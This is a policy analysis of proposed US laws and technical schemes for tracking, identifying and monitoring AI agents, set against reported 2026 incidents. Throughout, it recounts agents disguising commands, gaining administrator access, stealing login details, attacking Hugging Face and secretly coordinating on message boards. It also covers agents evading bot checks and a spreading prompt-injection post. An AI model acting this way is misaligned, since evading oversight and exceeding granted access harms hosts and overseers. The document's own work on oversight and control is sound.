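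The bill would cover a hosting provider because it has agents on its systems, not because it carries their messages. If Cloud A sells services to a federal agency, it would have to list, verify and monitor at least the agents that it buys or deploys itself. It is less clear whether this would extend to agents that customers run on rented machines, since the summary refers to every agent "operating on their systems". If so, Cloud A would need a live inventory of its customers' agents, which is a much larger job and might require looking inside the machines. A content host such as DseWiki has no federal contract and could ignore the standards.

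OpenAI knew without an inventory that it had agents on its package store. Tamper-proof logs would have been more useful, because agents had disguised some of their commands and later obtained administrator access. Real-time monitoring might also have caught the stolen login details on 10 July, a day before hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. But all of these records would stay with the organisation that kept them, and the sponsors' summary contains no duty to report an incident to anyone.

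The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, and Infoblox, which sells services built on the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox particularly likes the proposal to find agents through that system. Both companies could expect new business from the standards, so their support is better evidence that the bill is workable than that it is needed.

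Gottheimer's office says the bill was introduced on 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it as announced but not formally introduced, and by 21 September IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) described it as introduced. It does not seem to have advanced since, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of the session.

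### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It is much more specific than the Stop Rogue AI Act and would bind the companies it covers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would define a "covered entity" as a company that operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would revise these definitions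 within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change quickly.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
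- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second has a damage threshold. Agents that set up a message board against their operator's wishes might well fall under the fourth, even if the board did little harm.

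If DHS found that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (technical records of what the model did). The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The duty to preserve records would start only with an order, which may come weeks after the event, whereas agents in the package store had administrator access within days.

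*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack. The published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and its definition of an incident fits the attack poorly. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. DHS could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

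The bill's commercial conditions might also exclude unreleased models. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, which OpenAI neither sold nor offered to anyone. The bill would cover OpenAI for the models it sells, but it isn't clear that the company would have to report on one it kept to itself. If the bill excludes both tests and unreleased models, it leaves out many of the cases that prompted calls for it. The German wiki case might be easier to include, because the agents there were apparently in training, which is not quite the same as testing.

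The bill would not cover a cloud provider that only rents out machines. It could cover one that sells access to a large model as a hosted service, if the provider earns enough from that service. A covered provider would need the means to cut off an account or pattern of use, and would have to report incidents it became aware of, but it would not have to read agents' messages or look for incidents. The bill would not apply to wikis or package registries unless they sell a very large model of their own.

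Lieu said in August that he wanted the bill passed this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). As of the start of December, it does not appear to have left committee. Moran and two Democrats now co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members so far and may give the bill a better start if it is reintroduced.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October. It would make developers and operators pay, or face prosecution, when their agents hack into computers. It would not set a monitoring standard or create a reporting system.

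At present, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, generally requires intent, so a company that did not know what its agents were doing is hard to prosecute under it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts at an October event in Washington similarly cautioned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

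The bill would make operators and developers easier to hold liable, according to MeriTalk. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders. A developer that tests its agents' hacking ability, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym, could hardly claim not to know that they might be able to hack.

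The duties fall on hosting providers only where they develop or run agents themselves. Cloud A would be liable for its own agents. Whether it would also be liable for customers' agents would depend on how courts read "operator", although renting out a machine seems different from knowingly running the agent on it. For DseWiki, the bill would matter only as a possible remedy if it were a victim, and the remedy would be weak. Agents that post on a page anyone may edit are probably not hacking, even if they make many pages. To bring a private claim under the existing Act, a victim must also show at least $5,000 in losses and know whom to sue, which most of the 2026 hosts did not know for months.

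Liability could make developers monitor more closely, as Hawley expects, but it could also make them disclose less, because a company that tells a host the agents were its own provides the first evidence against itself. OpenAI already faces two suits, one from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and one from Florida's attorney general. It has cited its published technical report in its defence against the first, so openness can also help a defendant. Reducing the penalty for developers that promptly tell the victim would make disclosure easier, but the published descriptions of this bill mention no such reduction.

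Dickinson Wright was still discussing the bill as a proposal on 9 November. Hawley chairs the subcommittee that held the September hearing on rogue agents, but the Democrats, Murphy's party, will take over the committees in January. The bill will probably need them to take it up.

### The FRONTIER Act and the calls for investigation

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes closest to a general reporting system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to checks by independent verification organisations. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.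 According to WLRN, a new under secretary of commerce would license the verification organisations. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The main duties would apply to a cloud provider if it also trained such models, as Google does, and they would apply to it as a developer. The bill grew out of a June draft that covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Small content hosts earn far less than that.

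Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but in November Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. The original would have replaced state rules on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, so the expanded version looks more like a plan for the next Congress than a bill this one will pass.

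The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), one of the smaller proposals, dates from June and would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists as S. 5051, is mainly about agents' access to platforms. A business group called the Leadership Now Project has asked for mandatory incident reporting.

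The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal that goes beyond reporting. METR wants companies to log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst more deeply, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were on, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

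The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues met only part of that description, because OpenAI excluded the incidents that occurred during training, and pursuing METR's questions about causes would lead back to training. METR has an interest in such investigations because it would be an obvious candidate to carry them out. It also has grounds for asking for them, since a report it published in May had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

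A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower first inquiries that would give the public and other affected parties basic facts sooner. Of METR's proposals, this one would help hosts most. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to investigate as well. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) asks lawmakers to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congress can compel a company to hand over documents, which neither METR nor a wiki's owner can do.

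### Whether anyone would have to tell the host

| Measure | Standing | Who receives a report | Deadline | Notice to an affected host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary, in use | The public | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Possible in complex cases |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill | Nobody | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | DHS | 15 days after the company becomes aware | None; operators and users hear of an emergency order |
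| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | Nobody | None | None in published descriptions |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Presumably the Commerce Department | Not settled | None in published descriptions |
| METR's proposal | Recommendation | The public and other parties | Basic facts first, the rest in weeks or months | Suggested, not a right |

None of these would give a small host a right to be told. The AI Kill Switch Act comes nearest, but it would require notice only after an emergency order and only to operators and users of the AI system, which would not include the owner of a wiki where agents have left messages. The bill would also exempt the non-public information that companies send to DHS from freedom of information laws, so the owner could not use those laws to get it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, also requires companies to report serious incidents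 to public authorities.

If the bill had been in force in June and had covered the German wiki, and if the visitors on 26 June were OpenAI's staff, the company would have had to report by about 11 July. DHS would have known about the board about seven weeks before the outside researchers found it, but Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, might still have learned about it from the researchers.

Direct notice would have helped the hosts. If OpenAI had noticed its agents' attempt to steal API keys from RubyGems and told the registry, the registry could have closed the security hole up to two months earlier. DseWiki would have benefited less, since most of the damage was over by late June, but its operator would have known whom to ask for help with the cleanup. Such a notice need not include any chain of thought or trade secrets. The dates, network addresses, accounts and a contact at the developer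 would be enough for most purposes.

US breach notification laws already provide a model for this. They require companies to tell people when they have exposed their personal information. They don't cover a wiki full of test answers, because no personal data has leaked. Requiring companies to notify the owners of affected systems too would be a modest change compared with most of what these bills propose, and oddly, none of the sponsors has suggested it.

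### The objection from OpenAI's own record

The obvious objection to relying on developers is that OpenAI was the developer in nearly every known case and either missed what its agents were doing or kept it quiet. Its staff overlooked messages on the company's own server, and they realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had called the FBI, as The Decoder notes.

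The German wiki case is worse for OpenAI because, according to Reuters, its officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* gives the company's explanation that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Neither reason bears on whether to tell the person whose site had received thousands of unwanted edits, though both may be fair reasons for not publishing a research finding. NDTV also notes that OpenAI acknowledged some cases, including RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

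Supporters of developer monitoring can answer that the wiki case is evidence against voluntary disclosure, not against monitoring. OpenAI had found the board and lacked only a duty to tell anyone. Making hosts do the monitoring would not have created that duty, and the hosts had far less information. The supporters seem to be right about this. Since September, under pressure from journalists, senators and at least two lawsuits, OpenAI has written to dozens of third parties, which suggests it could have written to some of them earlier.

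The answer works less well for the cases that OpenAI missed. A reporting duty that begins when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't cover incidents the company overlooks, and it gives companies a slight incentive not to look. The "had reason to know" test in the Hawley-Murphy bill is better in this respect, but it applies only to hacking. METR's logs and outside investigators would also help, if the investigators could choose what to examine. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September that the industry's monitoring was not yet good enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed.

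Even a diligent developer can report only on agents whose records it holds. When an operator runs an open model on a rented machine, the developer has no records to search, and several people may have modified the model since its release. Only the operator has the full record, and an operator who set the agents to do harm will not report them.

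## The view that hosts should identify agents instead of reading their messages

A host that relies on developers must wait for one of them to notice a problem and report it. With an agent identifier, the host could see from its own records whose agent had posted and whom to contact. Supporters of identifiers argue that this would give hosts most of what they need without anyone reading the messages.

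### What a host could do with an identifier

RubyGems would probably have gained the most from identifying agents. If the uploads in May had carried an identifier for OpenAI, RubyGems's security team could have blocked only OpenAI's agents, instead of closing sign-ups to everyone, and written to the company the same day. Wikimedia could have slowed the agents that were making millions of requests and left other bots unaffected. DseWiki's operator could have let agents read pages but not edit them. A host can make any of these decisions without reading a message.

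Reading the text would not always have helped. A host that cannot decode messages like those in OpenAI's package store can still count how many came from one sender.

The idea goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several co-authors. They note that after an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, or whom to ask to shut the system down. They propose giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies a particular aircraft. Anyone who deals with the system could then look up information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, treats IDs as one of several shared systems that agents will need, along with separate channels for agents' traffic and ways to report incidents.

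An ID for each instance would be more useful to a developer than a company name. The names agents made up on DseWiki presumably matched nothing in OpenAI's records. With an instance ID, OpenAI's staff could have gone straight from an unwanted edit to the transcript of the agent that made it.

An identifier shows who sent a message, but not whether the message was harmful. Two agents that agreed to fix prices could both be properly identified, and a host would have no reason to investigate them. The identifiers would help a competition authority once somebody had complained.

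### How an agent signs a request

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a user name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. One of its working groups has been drafting a version for bots, called Web Bot Auth. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent posts a request for quotes on a trade forum that uses this method.

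The bicycle maker's software first creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on the maker's website. Nobody else has to approve this. Under a stricter scheme, a registry would check who the company is before listing its key.

When the agent posts, the software lists the forum's web address, the current time, the signature's expiry time and which key it is using. It uses the private key to compute a signature from this list, then puts the signature in the request's headers, along with the address where the forum can find the public key. The language model does not need access to the private key, and it is safer not to give it access.

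The forum's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy from an earlier visit, and checks that the signature matches. It also checks that the request names this forum and has not expired, so that someone who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after it expires. The signature doesn't have to cover the text of the post, so the server can do all of this without examining the text.

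The forum then logs metadata: the key, the website behind it, the time, the page and the size of the post. If the agent misbehaves, the forum can block the key at once, but only on its own site. The bicycle maker can withdraw the key by deleting it from its website, and other hosts will stop accepting it when they next refresh their copies.

A valid signature proves only that the sender controls a key on a particular web domain. A new domain costs a few dollars, so spammers can sign their requests too. The host still needs to know who runs the domain, or at least how that domain's agents have behaved in the past.

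### Who issues identifiers now

At present, companies mostly issue identifiers to their own agents. In 2025, OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT agent, a consumer product. Investigators who traced OpenAI's agents in training in 2026 had to rely on user names and network addresses, so either those agents did not sign their requests or the sites did not keep the signatures. The first explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that OpenAI could identify its agents to hosts but did so only for the agents it sold.

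Other schemes work inside an organisation. Blycha and colleagues list Microsoft Entra Agent ID among the tools that are making it easier to identify agents and manage them from creation to retirement. Entra Agent ID gives an agent an entry in its organisation's directory, much like an employee's account, so an administrator can limit what the agent opens or switch it off. This helps a company keep track of its own agents, but is little help to an outside wiki unless the agent also presents a credential that the wiki can check.

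Some people want identifiers that also establish who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal registry that would tie every AI system to one or more identified people or organisations. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports growing calls for "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. NIST has also started an initiative on agent standards.

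Governments may not need to build much of this themselves. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that companies have good reasons to build most of it, because agents are worth more to customers if websites will deal with them. The only task he thinks clearly requires a government is letting others verify official IDs. The brake cable supplier, for example, might want proof that the buyer's agent represents a registered company. Beyond that, he would have governments monitor whether private systems are secure, treat all agents fairly and work with one another, and do more only if those systems fail.

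Chan's argument is convincing for agents that have customers, but the agents on the unsanctioned message boards had none. They were in training or under test, so OpenAI would not have lost a sale if a wiki had turned them away. Chan expects companies to have weaker incentives where the public benefits rather than the buyer. Identifying agents in training to the sites they visit looks like such a case, so companies may not do it without a legal duty or at least public pressure.

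### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of this bill on 29 June and introduced it on 21 July. The bill would create a federal registry of agents, but its main purpose is to promote competition. Warner wants people to be able to use an agent of their choice on big platforms, including a shopping agent that competes with the platform's own. Biometric Update points out that the draft is not a general law for all AI systems.

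The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to act on a large online platform, within limits and with authorisation the user can revoke. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill as introduced describes the same main parts, although details may have changed.

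The provider of an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), promises a system "swift enough" to approve new services and curtail bad ones, but 180 days is a long time for a product of this kind.

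A registered agent would owe its user duties similar to those of a lawyer or a trustee. It would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and never put its own interests first. It could not use the data for advertising. No contract could waive these duties, and if an agent broke them, the FTC could remove its provider from the registry or seek a fine, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

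The platform would have several duties of its own:

- It would maintain an interface through which agents could do what their users can do, on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.
- It would set security and privacy standards for agents, file them with the FTC for publication, and report suspected breaches.
- If it refused an agent under those standards, it would explain why to the FTC and to the agent's provider. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, a figure the draft leaves in brackets, and could appeal to the FTC.

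The platform could limit how many requests an agent makes and charge for heavy use in proportion to its costs. It could turn away any agent whose provider had not registered, whose user had withdrawn consent, or that had repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity.

This is close to what supporters of identifiers want, because the platform would decide largely by who an agent works for and how it behaves. The draft does not require platforms to read messages, though they would need some way to notice the breaches they have to report. It would also allow an agent to hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission, and the second agent would then owe the user the same duties.

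The draft is less useful for investigating what agents did. Providers would have to keep real-time records of their agents' actions, but the records would be kept for the user, who could ask for their deletion, and a platform would have no right to see them. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

It would not have prevented the 2026 cases either. DseWiki and RubyGems are far too small to count as large platforms, and no user had authorised the agents on them. Wikipedia is a harder case because it has more than 50 million American readers, but they are not obviously "customers or subscribers", and the FTC generally has no power over non-profits.

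The registry would also present agents as trusted before anyone can reliably check whether they deserve it. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, makes this point about the draft in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). She writes that it is technically very hard to keep agents faithful to their users and to verify that they have stayed so, and that even willing providers may not fully control what their agents do. A host should therefore use a listing to find the responsible company, not as evidence that the agent is safe.

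The U.S. Senate's record lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee, where it appears to have stayed. The bill has the same January deadline as the others.

### What identification would require of a cloud and a wiki

The table compares a large cloud provider with a volunteer wiki such as DseWiki, assuming that both adopt signed requests. The costs are rough estimates because they would depend heavily on the design.

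| Task | Large cloud provider | Volunteer wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Issue identifiers | Offer signing to customers who run agents. A moderate cost, since it already manages accounts and keys | None |
| Check signatures | Add checks to its own gateways. Very little computing per request | Install and maintain new software. Perhaps several days of a programmer's time at first |
| Keep records | Store signature data for very large numbers of requests, and protect it | Add a few fields to the log. Almost free |
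| Block and report | Staff a desk for complaints and appeals. Probably the largest cost | Block a key and send an email. Perhaps an hour per case |
| Deal with visitors who have no identifier | Few cases, because customers already have accounts | Turn some people away, or leave a gap for agents |
| AI AGENT Act | Probably nothing for renting out machines. The full duties for any consumer service above the threshold | None |

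The programmer's time may be the hardest item for a wiki to find, because a site as quiet as DseWiki is unlikely to have anyone willing to rewrite its software. Its operator could instead route the site's traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which can check signatures for it, often at little or no cost. But Cloudflare decrypts the traffic to do this, including what people write in private areas of the site. An operator who chose identifiers to avoid reading messages would therefore have given another company the ability to read them.

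### Agents that present no identifier

An agent that is breaking its operator's rules has no reason to identify itself as an agent. Warner's draft lets a platform turn away agents from unregistered providers, but the platform first has to recognise that a visitor is an agent. Chan warns that capable agents may get past the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Websites could also confuse agents, for instance with irrelevant content that people can't see, but he is unsure how long this would work. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that Warner's draft does not address agents that control a person's browser and so look to the platform like that person.

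A careful operator can largely overcome this objection by putting the private key in a gateway, a machine that all of the agents' outgoing traffic passes through, and having it sign every request. An agent then cannot leave the signature off. The agents on DseWiki probably reached it through the connection OpenAI had given them for reading the web. If a gateway had signed that traffic, the wiki's log would have shown from the first edit that OpenAI was responsible. Because web traffic uses HTTPS, the gateway would have to decrypt each request to add the signature, but an operator can set up its own machines to allow this.

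The gateway works only if agents can't get around it. In May some of OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package store, so the gateway would have had to cover the store's traffic too. Agents might also steal somebody else's key, and a host would then blame the wrong company. OpenAI's agents did obtain working login details for Hugging Face. Short-lived keys would limit the damage but not remove the problem.

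These identifiers would not stop an operator who wants agents to do harm, because that operator controls the gateway and can turn the signing off or register a new domain each week. Identifiers are therefore most useful against accidents and negligence by companies willing to be found. Nearly all the known boards of 2026 fit that description, or would have if OpenAI had been more forthcoming, but there is no reason to think that future ones will.

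### People who have no identifier

A host could close the gap by refusing all unidentified traffic, but this would also shut out people who can't or won't identify themselves, and many sites rely on such visitors. Some of them, such as an employee reporting misconduct or someone living under a government that punishes criticism, have good reasons not to identify themselves. If a host cannot tell agents from people, it can't enforce an identification rule for agents without asking people to prove something too. Chan gives the example of review sites, which might demand a real-world ID, or at least a social media account, for every review, not just those that look machine-made.

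Registration would also hurt small operators. Under Warner's draft, someone who writes an agent for personal use counts as a provider and would have to register with the FTC before letting it manage their own account on a large platform. Many hobbyists would not bother, even though registering by self-attestation might take only a few minutes. An archivist or a student who runs a simple script on smaller sites could face similar demands if those sites copied the rule.

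A host could instead treat unidentified visitors as guests, who may read freely and post a little, and reserve larger allowances for identified agents. This would have slowed the flood at RubyGems, where the problem was volume. It would have helped DseWiki less, because agents there made nearly 17,000 edits under about 3,700 names. That is an average of fewer than five edits per name, so a limit on each account would hardly have affected them. A limit on each network address would have worked better if the agents shared a few addresses.

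The IETF's Privacy Pass standard also lets people prove that they are allowed in without revealing who they are. A trusted company checks a visitor once, perhaps by confirming that they use a genuine phone, and issues tokens that the visitor can present to other sites. The cryptography prevents the site and the company from linking a token to the visit in which the company issued it. This protects anonymity fairly well, but it excludes people whose devices the company does not accept. An agent could also use the tokens if someone gave them to it.

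### Who decides which agents may run

A registry gives whoever runs it power over everyone who uses agents. If most sites accepted only registered agents, removal from the registry would in effect end a provider's business. Warner's draft sets some limits on this power. The FTC could remove a provider only for breaking its duties to users, and platforms' reports on the agents they refuse would be public. The FTC also could not recognise a certification body that belonged to a single provider or platform, or got most of its revenue from one. But the draft lets the FTC set the procedure for removal, including any appeal, and a certification body could earn all its money from a few large developers without breaking the independence rule.

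Private control also carries the risk that platforms will discriminate against rivals' agents, which are much easier to pick out once agents carry reliable identifiers. PYMNTS reports that Amazon has changed its site's code to keep out competing agents, although its chief executive has said he is open to admitting them. Some technology companies worry that fewer people will see their advertisements if agents visit sites for them. Chan describes subtler forms of favouritism, such as higher limits for favoured agents or bot filters that secretly exempt them. He had not seen evidence of this but thought governments should watch for it.

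Warner responds by combining the registry with a right of entry, so that a large platform that demanded identification would also have to admit competitors on fair terms. That seems sensible for shopping sites, though Goodman notes that the European Union has found its similar rules hard to enforce against Apple and Meta. A right of entry would be wrong for small hosts, which should be free to refuse agents altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that even for large platforms, every interface they have to open is another place to attack them.

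The alternative is to have many issuers and let each host decide which to trust, as Web Bot Auth allows. No single body could then ban an agent from the whole web. But small hosts would probably accept the default list of whichever company filtered their traffic, so a few such companies would hold much of the power to ban agents.

### Identification at the cloud

Agents that hide their identity from a host still have to run on someone's machines. Nearly all the edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. If the wiki's operator had sent Microsoft the addresses and times of the edits in June, Microsoft could probably have passed the complaint to OpenAI and asked for a reply, without reading any messages or giving the wiki the customer's name. Cloud providers can currently choose how seriously to take such requests, and Microsoft may have been reluctant to pass this one on because it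 is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

A more ambitious version would let hosts look up an address and receive a code that stands for the customer behind it. The wiki could then have seen that one customer was responsible for thousands of edits under different names, and blocked that customer without blocking the rest of Azure. The cloud provider would need to give each host a different code for the same customer, so that hosts couldn't track the customer across sites by comparing codes.

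This approach addresses much of the objection about agents that present no identifier, because it does not require cooperation from the agents or their operators. It also would not affect anonymous visitors at home, who do not browse from rented servers, but it would affect people who use a privacy service that runs on a cloud. It would move most of the work from volunteers to companies that can afford it.

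Identifying agents through their hosts would still miss those that run on an operator's own computers or on a cloud that ignores complaints. About 250 of the edits on DseWiki came from outside Azure. The customer may also be a reseller with thousands of clients, in which case the host depends on the reseller to keep records and respond to inquiries. If a customer opened an account with a false name and a stolen card, a code for that customer would let the host block the account but would not identify who was responsible for the agents.

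## The view that hosting providers should record, inspect and cut off agent traffic

If Microsoft had told the German wiki that a single customer was behind thousands of edits, the wiki could have blocked that customer but still would not have known what the edits were for. Supporters of a more demanding view want hosting providers to record what agents do on their systems, inspect the records and cut off agents that cause harm. Their proposals range from optional logs to lists of banned agents that cloud and internet companies would enforce, but the most demanding ones have not been put into practice.

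### What only the host can see

Suppose three suppliers of brake cables each send an agent to sell on the same online marketplace, with instructions to earn as much as possible. After a few weeks, each agent has found that the other two match any price cut and often match a rise. All three settle on €4.50 for a cable that used to cost €3.70. Each supplier's log shows an agent that watched the market and adjusted its price, which is what the supplier wanted. Only the marketplace has all three sets of records, so only it can easily see that the prices move together.

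Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, give a similar example and add that when agents collude, their operators usually profit at customers' expense, so the operators have little reason to look for the problem. As evidence they cite a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs could not communicate with each other. That software did not use language models, but researchers have since produced similar behaviour in simulations with agents that do.

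The petrol station case is better evidence for recording what agents do than for reading what they write, because the programs exchanged no messages for a host to inspect.

Hosts have more reason to read messages when harmful instructions spread through text. An agent may read a hidden command in a forum post, obey it, and pass it on to agents at other companies. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook that counted 506 attempts of this kind in 72 hours, of which 60 were copies of one post by the same author. A company whose agent had read one of the copies might notice a single odd request in its logs. Moltbook could have seen all 60 and deleted them, protecting every agent that had not yet read them. For a time, though, outsiders could edit existing Moltbook posts without logging in, so a post that was harmless when the host checked it could become harmful later. A host with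 that problem would have to recheck posts after every edit.

The unsanctioned message boards of 2026 support this view less than they seem to, because nearly all the agents on them belonged to OpenAI, which therefore had records of both sides of the messages. OpenAI's handling of those records is a reason to distrust a developer, but it does not show that only hosts could see the harm.

There is also little deliberate traffic between different companies' agents so far. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that firms rarely connect their agents on purpose, even internally. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. Supporters can answer that monitoring is cheaper to build now than to add once millions of agents depend on systems without it. This is plausible, but hosts that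 build early will have to guess what to look for.

### The first proposals

Later proposals take much of their vocabulary from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines "visibility" as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. The paper examines three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Each can be more or less intrusive, depending on how much detail it collects.

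Their scheme would leave most of the recording to the "deployer", the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users. A deployer generally sees far more of what an agent does than any one website does.

Hosts become more important when there is no deployer, for example when someone downloads an open model and runs many agents on rented machines. The cloud provider may then be the only company able to oversee them, and Chan and colleagues suggest it as a partner. They also want visibility into agents that a company uses only internally, which they say could matter a lot at companies such as cloud providers. OpenAI's package store was an internal system of this kind, though Chan and colleagues' definition of a deployed agent may not cover one still in training.

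They wanted more research before anyone adopted these measures, particularly on privacy and on how much power the measures would give to the companies that carried them out. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) was less cautious and urged governments to promote agent identifiers and to work with developers on analysing agents' logs. Researchers had so far protected privacy by giving agents test tasks, which reveal less about how agents behave in ordinary use. Neither paper's proposals would have placed a definite duty on a wiki or a package registry.

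### What the Australian report asks of operators and hosts

Reid and colleagues are more specific about who would do the work. They distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared environments where several organisations have agreed on rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

When one organisation governs all the agents, it is responsible for every control. Whenever one agent handed work to another, the software would fill in a human-readable form listing the sender, recipient, goal, task and relevant background. The organisation would also build a graph of which agents pass information to which. Its staff would have tools to search, group and summarise the records instead of reading them line by line. They would approve high-impact actions before agents took them and could examine the rest later. They would also need the authority to stop an agent,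 take away its tools or undo its actions.

Such a graph could have helped OpenAI. Its agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, so a graph of them exchanging files would have looked wrong even to someone who could not decode the messages. The forms would have helped less, because they cover handoffs that an organisation has designed, and these agents were communicating through a system meant for installing software. OpenAI would have had to draw the graph from the store's access records.

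Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how much each reviewer has to check. If more work arrives than the staff can handle, the organisation should hire more reviewers or slow the agents down. It should also slip known failures into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A company can slow down its own agents, but Cloud A could hardly make thousands of customers' agents wait until its reviewers were free.

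In a shared environment such as a marketplace, some of the work moves to whoever runs it. The report's suggestions for that host include the following:

- It would keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents.
- It would restrict agents to approved channels that it monitors.
- It would label data and instructions with their origin, so that it could trace a malicious instruction back to its source.
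- It would look for patterns across all the agents, such as prices that rise together, and automatically pause activity or suspend agents when a pattern crosses a threshold.

The operators would still monitor their own agents' messages and reasoning, and the host's terms could require them to share the results. Signing a log entry would commit an operator to that account of events, though it would not prove the account true. The signature would be useful in a dispute because the operator could not quietly change its account later.

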